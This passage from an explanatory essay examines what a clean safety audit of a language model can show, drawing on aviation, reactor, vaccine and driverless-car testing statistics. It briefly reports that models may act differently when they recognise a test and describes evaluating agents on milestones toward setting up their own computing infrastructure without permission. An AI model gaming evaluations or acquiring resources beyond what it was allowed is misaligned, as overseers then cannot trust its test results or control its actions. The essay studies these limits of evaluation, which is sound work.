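Engineers who write aircraft software ran into this limit decades ago, with a far stricter target. A common requirement for life-critical systems was a failure probability of about one in a billion for a flight of up to ten hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center worked out how long it would take to test for it.

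If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in ten hours, its average time to failure is about ten billion hours. Testers can run several copies at once, which divides the wait by the number of copies.

| Copies on test | Expected time until one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

These are the times to see a single failure, and Butler and Finelli point out that one failure is too little data for a sound conclusion. To demonstrate the required failure rate with 95% confidence, the test would have to run three times as long without a failure, or about 340 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli add that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

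Butler and Finelli also tried to shorten the testing time with a reliability growth model. Researchers had earlier removed faults from a program one at a time and measured how often it failed on a random input. Over six stages of repair, the rate fell from 98% to 0.08%. Butler and Finelli fitted a line to the logarithms of these rates and extended it to the rate that a flight-control system would need. On that trend, engineers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

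Language models have one advantage over flight-control programs, whose failure rate per input has to be extraordinarily low. A flight-control program typically handles ten or more inputs a second, so a ten-hour flight gives it at least 360,000 chances to fail. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing a system with only one input a month would take about 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. They doubted that this would help much in practice, partly because testers also have to determine whether each output is right, which often takes longer than producing it. Anyone auditing a language model has the same problem, because a developer can generate 30,000 answers quickly but people still have to read them.

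DO-178B, a 1992 standard for airborne software, set no numerical limit on the rate of software errors, on the grounds that the available methods could not estimate it with enough confidence. Instead, it relied on rules for how developers design and check the software. Daniels and Tudor, who also distrust such estimates, report that its successor, DO-178C, takes the same position. Littlewood objects that good practice is necessary but that nobody has shown it to be sufficient for such low failure rates. He accepts that some civil aircraft lived up to engineers' claims, but this became clear only after years of service.

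### Reactor protection systems

Nuclear engineers could choose an easier problem. A reactor's protection system monitors readings such as temperature and pressure, and shuts the reactor down when they leave the safe range. It has to act only on these rare occasions, called demands, so its failure rate is a probability per demand, just as a language model's is per answer. A simulator can produce thousands of demands, and the results are fairly easy to judge because the reactor should shut down every time.

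The original target for the primary protection system's software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was one failure in 10,000 demands. According to Littlewood, the experts who reviewed the software had records of how it was developed, an analysis of the code and the results of intensive tests. But the tests did not represent the demands the system would meet in operation, so the experts could not calculate a failure rate from them. They agreed that the evidence was strong enough to support a rate of one in 1,000, but not one in 10,000. A review of the wider plant then found that one in 1,000 was sufficient.

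Statistical testing came after licensing. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, report that testers ran the system through 5,000 simulated demands to support the claim of one failure in 1,000. That is slightly more than the 4,603 given by the zero-failure formula at 99% confidence. Littlewood's paper can be read as saying that 46,000 demands were run, but that figure is for the abandoned target.

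The simulated demands had to resemble real ones in both content and frequency. *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software* (May, Hughes and Lunn, 1995) describes how to add randomness to an existing plant model so that its outputs follow the distribution expected in operation. Littlewood and Wright describe a similar arrangement for an unnamed reactor. The testers first drew a type of accident at random, such as a pipe break, and then its details, such as the size and location of the break.

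IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, includes figures of this kind. It defines four "safety integrity levels", and Annex D of Part 7 lists how many demands existing software must handle without failure to qualify for each level. Daniels and Tudor reproduce the list.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure per demand | Clean demands, 95% confidence | Clean demands, 99% confidence |
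|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 300 | 460 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |

The figures are rounded from those derived above and calculated for the strict end of each band. By sample size alone, an audit of 300 answers with no failures would match the lowest of the four levels.

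Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) accept the annex's statistics, but in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* they call its guidance sparse and sometimes misleading. Safety assessors had told them that many developers simply want to enter the hours their software has already run and read off a level. That calculation is valid only if the software will face the same distribution of inputs as before and if someone noticed every past failure. Ladkin and Littlewood think these conditions usually do not hold.

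For the UK EPR, a newer reactor design, EDF and AREVA proposed 5,000 statistical tests on the protection system's actual equipment and offered to look into running 50,000 on a simulator as research. In *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures*, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation still expected 50,000 tests. It asked the companies to work out how many they could reasonably run, and noted that such tests should use the final version of the software.

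The regulator's current guidance, ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), treats one failure in 10,000 demands as the best claim that current techniques can justify for a single computer-based safety system. It says that supporting this claim with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 trials without a failure. A best estimate at 50% confidence takes only about 7,000, but the guidance accepts such estimates for modeling a plant's overall risk, not for showing that the software is fit for use. Besides statistical evidence, it requires developers to show that they built the software well and independent teams to examine it.

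When a plant needs a lower failure rate than this, its designers add a second system. The whole protection system at Sizewell B had a target of one failure in ten million demands, which no test could have demonstrated directly. Its designers typically claimed one in 1,000 for the software and one in 10,000 for a much simpler backup without software, and multiplying the two gives the target rate.

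The multiplication works only if the two systems fail independently. In experiments, programs that separate teams wrote to the same specification did not. Littlewood's explanation is that designers tend to make similar mistakes and that some inputs are hard for any program, so if one program fails on an input, the other is more likely to fail on it too. ONR therefore expects the backup to be simple hardware in most cases where a single computer-based system is not enough. A second language model that checks the first one's answers is closer to a second complex program than to a hard-wired backup, so a developer can't assume that the failure rates multiply.

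### Vaccines and driverless cars

Vaccine developers ran into this limit with RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea in infants. It went on sale in the United States in 1998, and its maker withdrew it the following year after reports linked it to intussusception, a dangerous condition in which one part of the bowel slides into another. Later estimates put the extra risk at around one case per 10,000 vaccinated infants, but the trials before licensing had included only about 10,000 vaccinated infants. At that rate, a group of 10,000 has a 37% chance of showing no extra cases.

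Some infants develop intussusception without any vaccine, so researchers also needed a comparison group, which makes a trial larger still. The main safety trial of RotaTeq, a later rotavirus vaccine, enrolled about 70,000 infants and gave half of them a placebo. Among the roughly 35,000 vaccinated infants, a risk like RotaShield's would have produced three or four extra cases on average. The vaccinated group was only slightly larger than the sample required by the zero-failure test for a rate of one in 10,000.

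The rule of three also applies to driverless cars, with miles in place of samples. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) starts from the death rate on American roads, which was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to cover without a death to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse. A hundred cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

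A larger fleet of 2,500 cars, each driving 300 miles a day, would cover the distance in about a year. But those miles would test only one version of the driving software. A company that updates it every few weeks would have to start again each time or find good reasons to believe the update made nothing worse.

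## What a clean audit predicts about deployment

A clean test, whether of miles driven or answers graded, puts an upper bound on the failure rate. Users and regulators care more about how many failures will occur in a day or year of service, and whether the system can run for a given period without failing.

### From a failure rate to a number of failures

If the failure rate is p, a system will produce m · p failures on average in m uses. The chance of at least one is

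1 − (1 − p)^m.

An audit's chance of catching a failure follows the same formula, with n in place of m, but m is usually thousands of times larger than n.

| Uses | Chance of a failure at 1 in 10,000 | Chance of a failure at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3% | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | virtually 100% | 63% |

The clean audit of 300 answers in the running example could not rule out about 10,000 failures a day. The developer can be 95% confident that the model has at least a 95% chance of avoiding any failure, but only over the next five answers.

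Even a very low failure rate adds up over many hours of use. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers the requirement that a critical aircraft system fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, that rate still means about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so the overall chance is higher.

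### A forecast from the test count alone

Finding the probability of a day without failures takes a Bayesian calculation, because the zero-failure bound doesn't give it. The calculation starts from a prior, a set of probabilities assigned to the possible failure rates before the audit. The simplest is the uniform prior, under which every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

A clean audit of n answers has probability (1 − p)^n if the failure rate is p, so after the audit each rate gets a weight proportional to (1 − p)^n. These weights add up to 1/(n + 1) over all rates from 0 to 1. Dividing by that total gives the updated distribution, (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. The chance of m more clean answers is the average of (1 − p)^m over this distribution:

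∫ (1 − p)^m · (n + 1)(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

By the rule of succession, which Laplace derived in the 18th century, the chance that the next answer is acceptable after n clean answers is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 300 clean answers, that chance is 99.7%. The chance that the next 300 are all acceptable is 301/601, or about one half. It falls to about 3% for the next 10,000 and 0.03% for the next million. To have a 95% chance of a million uses without a failure, the developer would first need about 19 million clean answers.

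The uniform prior also gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)). For 300 clean answers this is 0.99%, almost exactly the zero-failure bound. With this prior, it is therefore correct to read "95% confidence" as a 95% probability that the failure rate is below the bound, although in general this is a common mistake.

But the uniform prior is a strong assumption. It gives a 50% chance that the model fails on more than half of all queries, and only a one-in-10,000 chance that its failure rate is below one in 10,000. After 300 clean answers, the second probability rises to 3%. The forecast for 10,000 uses depends mostly on failure rates around or below one in 10,000, and the audit provides little evidence about rates that low. Some forecasts use more than the count of failures (Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a sample), but an ordinary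 audit provides only the count.

### Littlewood and Strigini's argument

Littlewood and Strigini derived a similar forecast for software that runs continuously. They assumed a constant but unknown failure rate per hour and treated all rates as equally likely. If the software has run for t₀ hours without failing, its chance of running for another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

The chance of another failure-free period of the same length is therefore exactly one half. The software would have to run for a billion hours without failure to have even odds of running another billion without one. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion the same year without using a Bayesian prior.

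Littlewood and Strigini conceded that their prior was unrealistic and worked out which priors, within a standard family, would give the required confidence after a clean test. Suppose the software must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but the test covers only 1,000. In two of their examples, almost all of the final confidence has to be there before the test. In one, the observer must already believe that the software has a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours, which the test raises to 50%. In the other, the starting belief is 49.9%.

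Anyone who wants to make strong claims from a short test therefore has to justify the prior. Littlewood and Strigini examined the usual justifications, including the developer's track record. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, the rule of succession gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next attempt will succeed. For a developer whose last ten rounds of training were all harmless, the chance that the next round is harmless would be 11/12, or about 92%. This estimate assumes that the new round is like the old ones and that the old ones are known to have been harmless, which small audits cannot establish.

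Formal proof can also provide evidence by showing that a program matches its specification. But proofs can contain mistakes, and they apply to a formal description of the system, not to the system in the real world. Combining a good track record with a long clean test is better than relying on either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini don't consider the improvement dramatic.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their argument after about 20 years and found its basic message still valid. They explained that the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its developers can collect, although some readers had credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Cheaper computing had made much longer tests possible, but it also moved the doubt to the test equipment and to the oracle that judges each result. Similarly,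 a developer who replaces human graders with an automatic one to reach 30,000 answers moves the doubt to the automatic grader.

They said that if they were rewriting the paper, they would put more emphasis on confidence in claims. They also wanted engineers to consider the "probability of perfection", the chance that a system has no faults at all. Good engineering practice aims to prevent and remove faults, so it is better evidence that no faults remain than that the failure rate is below a particular figure.

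### When the assessor knows more than the count

The main objection to the 50:50 forecast is that real assessors are never as ignorant as the uniform prior assumes. Laplace made the same point about his own rule. He used it to calculate, from 5,000 years of recorded sunrises, odds of about 1.8 million to one that the Sun would rise the next day, but added that the odds were far higher for anyone who understood why it rises.

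The objection is right about conventional software whose developers have followed strict procedures. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, set out a model that takes such knowledge into account. Let f be the probability that the system is entirely fault-free, and r its failure rate if it is not. A fault-free system never fails, so the chance of getting through m uses is

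f + (1 − f)(1 − r)^m.

The first term does not depend on m, and the second shrinks toward zero as m grows. If assessors are 99% sure that aircraft software has no dangerous faults, its chance of completing any number of flights without a dangerous failure is at least 99%.

A clean audit of n answers changes the forecast to

[f + (1 − f)(1 − r)^(n + m)] / [f + (1 − f)(1 − r)^n].

Nobody knows r, so Rushby and colleagues use whatever value makes the forecast worst. A high r would probably have shown up in the audit, and a very low one would do little harm in deployment, so the worst value lies in between. The next table applies this to a clean audit of 300 answers.

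| Further uses | Uniform prior | 50% chance of being fault-free | 90% chance of being fault-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 50% | 83% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 3% | 54% | 91% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03% | 50% | 90% |

The extra knowledge makes an enormous difference, but the bottom row almost exactly matches the assessor's starting belief, so the audit is no use for forecasting a million uses. The worst failure rate over that many uses is about one in 120,000, which an audit of 300 would almost certainly miss and a million uses would almost certainly expose.

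Rushby and colleagues propose making shorter forecasts. An aircraft type may fly 100 million to a billion times over its life, while flight tests before certification might provide only 1,000 flights. Regulators can instead ask for confidence in only the first six months with a small fleet, then use that record to support the next six months with a larger one. Rushby and colleagues call this "bootstrapping". An AI developer could similarly release a model to a few users first, but the record is useful evidence only if someone notices the failures and the model stays the same.

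### Conservative Bayesian inference

Choosing the worst value of r is a simple case of conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a probability for every range of failure rates, and few assessors could defend such a detailed prior. In the conservative version, they state only a few beliefs they can justify, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below a certain figure. They then report the least favorable result that any prior consistent with those beliefs could give after testing.

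Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much a reliability claim can depend on an unjustified prior. With a uniform prior, 4,602 clean trials support a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands without failure, or about a 90% chance for the next 500. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rates, and assumed the worst case for the rest. The number of clean trials needed for the same claims rose to between about 39,000 and 52,000, depending on the claim and on where they drew the boundaries, so the detailed shape of the uniform prior had reduced the number needed by at least 34,000.

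A single failure can have an even larger effect. Suppose assessors give a probability that the system is fault-free but don't say how unreliable it might be if it has faults. One failure proves that it has faults, and their stated beliefs don't rule out a system that fails almost every time. The worst-case forecast of success falls to zero and stays there no matter how many successes follow. To avoid this, assessors need evidence that the system would be very reliable even if it had faults.

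"Conservative" here is relative to the evidence and the statistical model. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives the example of a driverless car's safety monitor, which can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. If the monitor has never failed, separating the two kinds of failure makes no difference to the analysis. After one failure, an analysis that combines them can return to 95% confidence in the monitor if enough successes follow. An analysis that starts from the same prior beliefs but records the kind of failure can never return to 95% confidence, because those beliefs allow for the possibility that a good monitor would never make that particular error.

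Assessors can avoid this dead end if they have reason to believe that even a good monitor occasionally makes both errors. Recovery may still take about a thousand times as many successes as in an analysis that lumps all failures together. Ignoring the kind of failure therefore makes the result too optimistic.

All these calculations assume that trials are independent. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found that if assessors doubt this assumption, further clean runs can eventually lower their confidence.

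Conservative Bayesian inference can also count old tests as partial evidence after a change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a driverless car that has run without failure in winter and will now run in summer. The assessor is 80% confident that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000 scenarios in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. The assessor wants to show that the summer rate is at most one in 1,000. With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record, the worst-case confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to only 89.9%, and further winter driving adds little. The 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones.

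That exchange rate depends on the car staying the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues count retraining as a change of context but leave changes to the system itself for future work. In a self-training loop, a developer who wanted to count earlier audits as evidence would have to justify high confidence that the new model is no worse than the old one, which is what the new audit is supposed to check.

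### Whether a language model can be fault-free

The more hopeful forecasts depend on the assumption that there is a real chance the system has no faults. That assumption is reasonable for a small conventional program, which might respond correctly to every input.

A language model that picks its words at random gives every word in its vocabulary some probability at each step, though often a tiny one. Unless the sampling settings exclude unlikely words or a filter blocks the result, any bad answer the model could write has some chance of appearing. Its failure rate can then be extremely small but not zero.

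This would matter little in practice if the rate were small enough. But if an assessor replaced "fault-free" with "fails less than once in a million answers" and were 90% sure of that, the guaranteed part of the forecast would shrink with use, from f to f · (1 − 1/1,000,000)^m after m answers. At a million queries a day, it would fall from 90% to 33% after one day and to below 0.1% after a week. To keep it above 80% for a year, the assessor would have to be 90% sure that the failure rate was below about one in three billion.

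Developers can remove the randomness by making the model always choose the most likely word. Perfection is then possible in principle, but the model would have to correctly answer every query its users might send. Work on other learned systems makes a high prior probability of perfection hard to defend, though it doesn't prove that every learned system must fail. In their 2026 paper, Salako and Muhammad assume that a learned classifier is imperfect. They cite a comparison of 16 pedestrian detectors on six datasets, which found persistent errors, and note that such a system only approximates an unknown function from a finite amount of data.

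AI models also mostly lack the evidence that supports such a probability in aviation. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical software, and Rushby and colleagues describe the work of meeting them as largely examining requirements and code and tracing one to the other. A model's weights contain no lines of code that an inspector could trace to a requirement about drug doses.

The hypothesis is more plausible for narrow failures that conventional software can prevent. For example, a simple filter that engineers can inspect could stop a model from ever printing a particular password, but no such filter can recognize every wrong dose.

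### Tasks of several steps

So far we have treated each use as a separate trial. But an agent (a model that acts by using tools) would need many steps to bring about some outcomes that worry AI developers, such as setting up its own computing infrastructure without permission. Evaluators often split a task like this into milestones. For each one, they start the agent from a prepared state and let it try a few times. Passing a milestone is the bad outcome, so an audit is clean if the agent never passes one.

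*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what a clean audit predicts about a long campaign of attempts. The prediction depends on how much progress the agent loses when an attempt falls short. Under "full reset", the agent returns to the beginning and has to pass all the milestones in an unbroken run. Under "full retention", it keeps every milestone it has passed and tries the next one again. Checkpoints are an intermediate case, in which the agent loses only its progress since the last checkpoint.

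In their main example, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many attempts a campaign could include before its chance of completing a task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. They use results from Phuong and colleagues, who in 2024 tested two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models on a task with four milestones. Neither model passed any milestone in ten unaided attempts at each.

| After an attempt falls short | To finish, the agent needs | Attempts covered by the audit |
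|---|---|---|
| It loses all progress | Four passes in a row | 169 |
| It keeps all progress | Four passes in total | 10 |

Both figures start from the ordinary zero-failure bound. For 40 clean attempts at 97.5% confidence, the bound on the chance of passing a milestone is 8.8%, if that chance is the same for all four. The chance of four passes in a row is then 0.088⁴, or about one in 16,600. In a campaign of B attempts, an unbroken run of four can start at no more than B − 3 places, so under full reset the chance of finishing is at most

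(B − 3) · 0.088⁴.

This stays below 1% up to 169 attempts. A more exact computer-assisted calculation extends the limit to 185.

Under full retention, the four passes can come at any point in the campaign. With an 8.8% chance of passing per attempt, the probability of at least four passes is about 0.8% in ten attempts, just over 1% in eleven, and more than 99.9% in 169. The same clean audit can therefore be reassuring or nearly worthless for a long campaign, depending on whether the agent can save its work.

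The gap widens for larger campaigns. Certifying that a four-milestone campaign of a million attempts has at most a one-in-10,000 chance of success takes about 1,200 clean responses under full reset and about 16 million under full retention. The number of clean responses needed grows in direct proportion to the number of attempts under full retention, but only with roughly the fourth root of that number under full reset, because each milestone multiplies the difficulty of an unbroken run.

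These results assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in deployment than from the prepared state in the audit, whatever has happened earlier in the campaign. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the "transport assumption". The audit cannot check it, because it never includes a full campaign. The assumption would fail if the agent learned from its mistakes, or if it reached a milestone in a more favorable state than the one the evaluators prepared. The model also assumes there is no shortcut around the milestones.

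The assumption can also fail when the same condition affects every attempt. Suppose 1% of campaigns have a hidden condition, such as a misconfigured server, and the agent passes every milestone in those campaigns and none in the others. If each test starts from a fresh campaign, the measured chance of passing each milestone would be 1%. For a task with two milestones, multiplying would give a 1 in 10,000 chance of finishing in two attempts, but the true chance is 1 in 100.

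## When the bound does not hold

The zero-failure bound depends on independent results, so a hidden condition that affects every attempt, such as a misconfigured server, undermines the bound as well as forecasts about long campaigns. Bishop and Povyakalo list the assumptions behind the version of the bound in IEC 61508, the safety standard for electronics. The tests must follow the same distribution as demands in service, they must be independent with respect to the cause of a failure, and testers must have an adequate way to detect any failure.

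Reactor protection systems satisfy the last two conditions fairly easily, because they reset after each shutdown and their failures are easy to spot. An audit of a language model can violate all three conditions and still find no failures.

### Answers that fail together

Suppose a team takes 30 questions, words each one ten ways, and grades the 300 answers. If the model fails on either all ten wordings of a question or none of them, the audit gives only 30 independent results. If it finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%, instead of the 1% that 300 independent results would give.

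Usually the wordings of a question will fail together only some of the time. Survey statisticians describe this with ρ, the correlation between results in the same group. For groups of m results, the "design effect" is

1 + ρ(m − 1),

a formula from the statistician Kish that *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites in arguing for analysis question by question. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives roughly the number of independent answers they are worth.

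| Correlation between wordings (ρ) | Design effect | 300 answers are worth | 95% bound if all are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 9.5% |

The design effect describes variance, so the middle rows are only approximate for a clean audit, but a direct calculation gives a similar answer. If the model fails on half the wordings of each difficult question, ten wordings of such a question will almost always produce at least one failure. Thirty clean questions then limit the share of difficult questions to 9.5% and the failure rate to half of that, about 4.8%.

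Correlations of this kind are common in real test sets. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Grouping the answers by problem gave a standard error 1.88 times the one calculated by treating them as independent. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of about 3.5, so the 2,500 answers provided about as much information as 700 independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, the ratio was 3.05. Both ratios are for accuracy, and rare failures may be more or less correlated.

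An auditor can't use Miller's correction after a clean audit. The corrected margin of error, like the usual one, shrinks to zero when every answer is acceptable, no matter how strongly different wordings of the same question tend to fail together. It is safer to count questions instead of answers, and better still to use the 300 gradings on 300 different questions.

### When more clean tests stop helping

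Failures can also come in runs, for example when an agent carries a mistake from one task to the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a simple model of this. Alongside the failure rate p, it has a second number, λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. The chance of a clean audit is then

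(1 − p) · (1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p))^(n − 1).

If λ equals p, a failure does not make the next answer more likely to fail, and the formula reduces to (1 − p)^n. If λ is larger, failures cluster, with longer stretches of successes between them. With a failure rate of one in 10,000 and a λ of 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average, and the model has a 74% chance of passing the 29,956-answer test, compared with 5% if failures were independent. If λ is 1, the answers are either all failures or all successes, and the model has a 99.99% chance of passing a test of any length.

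Because nobody knows λ in advance, Salako and Zhao use conservative Bayesian inference to find how much confidence an assessor can justify if he or she thinks the tests are probably independent but isn't sure. In their example, three assessors begin between 60% and 83% confident that a reactor protection system fails at most once in 10,000 demands. Each allows a 5% chance that the results are positively correlated.

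At first, the assessors' confidence grows almost as fast as if they had assumed independence. It then peaks and falls toward zero as more tests come back clean, whereas under the independence assumption it would have kept rising toward certainty.

The decline occurs because a very long clean record is unlikely if the tests are independent and the system sometimes fails, even rarely. But if the results are perfectly correlated, a system slightly worse than the target would produce that record almost every time. This possibility eventually outweighs the others, however little weight the assessor gave it at the start.

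A very small doubt about whether the tests are independent can raise the bound enormously. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* considers a system that has passed 100,000 tests without failure and has no chance of being fault-free. If the tests are assumed to be independent, the 99% bound on the system's failure rate is about one in 21,000. If the assessor initially gives a 0.35% probability to the tests being positively correlated, the bound is one in ten, about 2,000 times higher.

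Assuming independence makes little difference early in testing, especially when the assessor already has good evidence that the system is reliable. The assumption is also less dangerous when the system may be fault-free. Confidence then levels off instead of falling as clean results accumulate, because a perfect system would also produce an endless clean record. An assessor who starts with a 70% belief in perfection and a 5% belief in positive correlation can approach but never exceed 93% confidence. This is of little help to the auditor of a language model, because there is much less reason to believe that a language model is fault-free.

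A few failures can make higher confidence possible. Perfectly correlated tests would all fail or all succeed, so an isolated failure among many successes rules out perfect correlation. If the assessor's initial belief in positive correlation was weak enough, confidence can then approach 100%, although each failure greatly increases the number of successful tests required.

Auditors can remove the most obvious sources of correlation by drawing questions at random and starting a new session for each one. Past a certain point, though, they need a different kind of evidence to rule out unwelcome explanations for a clean record. Salako and Zhao mention that the tests may have been unusually easy or that the oracle may have missed the failures.

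### Questions that differ from those in use

An audit can be too easy because its mix of questions differs from the mix in deployment. If auditors know how large the difference is, they can correct for it.

Let A(x) be the share of query x in the distribution that the audit samples, and D(x) its share in deployment. Suppose that no query is more than W times as common in deployment as in the audit, so that D(x) ≤ W · A(x) for every x. Multiplying both sides by the query's chance of failure, q(x), and adding up over all queries gives

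Σ D(x) · q(x) ≤ W · Σ A(x) · q(x).

The left side is the failure rate in deployment. The right side is W times the failure rate on the audit's mix, which a clean audit limits to about 3/n. The bound for deployment is therefore at most

W · 3/n.

Suppose a clinic adopts the general-purpose assistant from the running example. Drug-dose questions make up one in 1,000 of the assistant's ordinary queries but one in 20 of the clinic's. If no other kind of question increases its share by a larger factor, W is 50, and 300 clean answers from ordinary traffic show only that the failure rate at the clinic is below about 50%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 1.5 million clean answers from ordinary traffic.

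Bishop and Povyakalo derive the same factor for reactor tests. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five kinds of demand, which gives a bound of 0.1%. Only six of the tests are of the rarest kind. If that kind makes up 10.2% of real demands instead of 0.2%, W is 51 and the bound rises to 5.1%, the same bound that about 59 tests would give if the proportions had not changed. An exact calculation gives 4.0%, so the simple formula is conservative. Running 300 extra tests of the rarest kind in advance would have kept the bound near 0.2%, which is one reason to sample rare kinds of question deliberately.

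If the audit leaves out some kind of question, no value of W is large enough, and no bound exists for that kind because the model could fail on every such question. If the missing kinds make up 2% of deployment queries, no number of clean answers to other questions can bring the overall bound below 2%.

Missing kinds of question are easy to overlook because W reflects only the categories that auditors have thought to compare. An audit might contain the right share of drug-dose questions but ask only about adults, while half the questions in deployment concern children. Auditors who had not thought to separate questions by patient age would miss this difference.

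Sampling from real traffic avoids much of this problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI researchers do this for a model that has no users yet. They take the openings of recent conversations, have the new model write the next reply, and check the replies for misbehavior. They report a test on GPT-5.4 in a post about the same work, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release*. When the rate of a kind of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of challenging prompts.

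OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* reports analyzing roughly 1.3 million conversations, all from ChatGPT users who let the company use their data to improve its models. The results therefore put no bound on failures that only other users' questions trigger. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

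### Failures that graders miss

If graders catch a fraction s of failures, the chance that they find a failure in a given answer is s · p. The chance of a clean audit becomes (1 − s · p)^n, and the usual bound is divided by s. If graders catch 70% of failures, 300 clean answers give a bound of about 1.4%, and certifying a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 42,800 clean answers instead of 29,956.

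A catch rate of 70% is not especially pessimistic, because people tend to miss rare targets more often than common ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target was reduced from 50% to 1%. Reading text for errors differs from scanning images, but failures at one in 10,000 are far rarer than the targets in that experiment.

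A clean audit provides no information about the catch rate, since graders who miss every failure also report none. Auditors can measure the catch rate by planting known failures among the answers. If graders catch 70 out of 100, the exact 95% interval for their catch rate runs from about 60% to 79%. At a catch rate of 60%, the bound for 300 clean answers would be 1.7%.

Planted failures may also make graders more alert, though the benefit may vary by kind of failure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 more displays that all contained a T and gave feedback after each added display. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often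 it appeared in the added displays.

Planting obviously wrong doses may therefore do little to help graders spot subtle errors, and a high catch rate for obvious errors doesn't mean graders will catch subtle ones. If graders always miss some kind of failure, the audit can't bound how often it happens.

### False alarms

Graders also flag some acceptable answers. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, a 29,956-answer test produces about 150 false alarms, compared with three real failures if the model is exactly at the target rate. A perfect model would therefore have virtually no chance of passing a test that allows zero failures. In an audit of 300 answers, its chance would still be only 22%.

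Health officials have the same difficulty when they try to show that a disease is gone. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* considers tests for two forms of tapeworm infection that clear 96% and 98% of uninfected people. If officials test 100 people and want 99% confidence that the infection rate is below 1%, a region with no infections passes only 9% to 13% of the time.

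Subtracting the expected number of false alarms does not solve the problem when failures are this rare. If f is the false-alarm rate, the share of answers that graders flag is on average

a = s · p + f · (1 − p),

and therefore p = (a − f)/(s − f). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies this correction to the scores of automatic graders, and it works well enough for common failures. But the number of false alarms in the large test has a standard deviation of about 12, which swamps three real failures. The auditor also has to know f very precisely, because an error of 0.01 percentage points is as large as the target itself. As *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains, graders' error rates are unknown in practice, and evaluators must estimate them from a separate calibration set.

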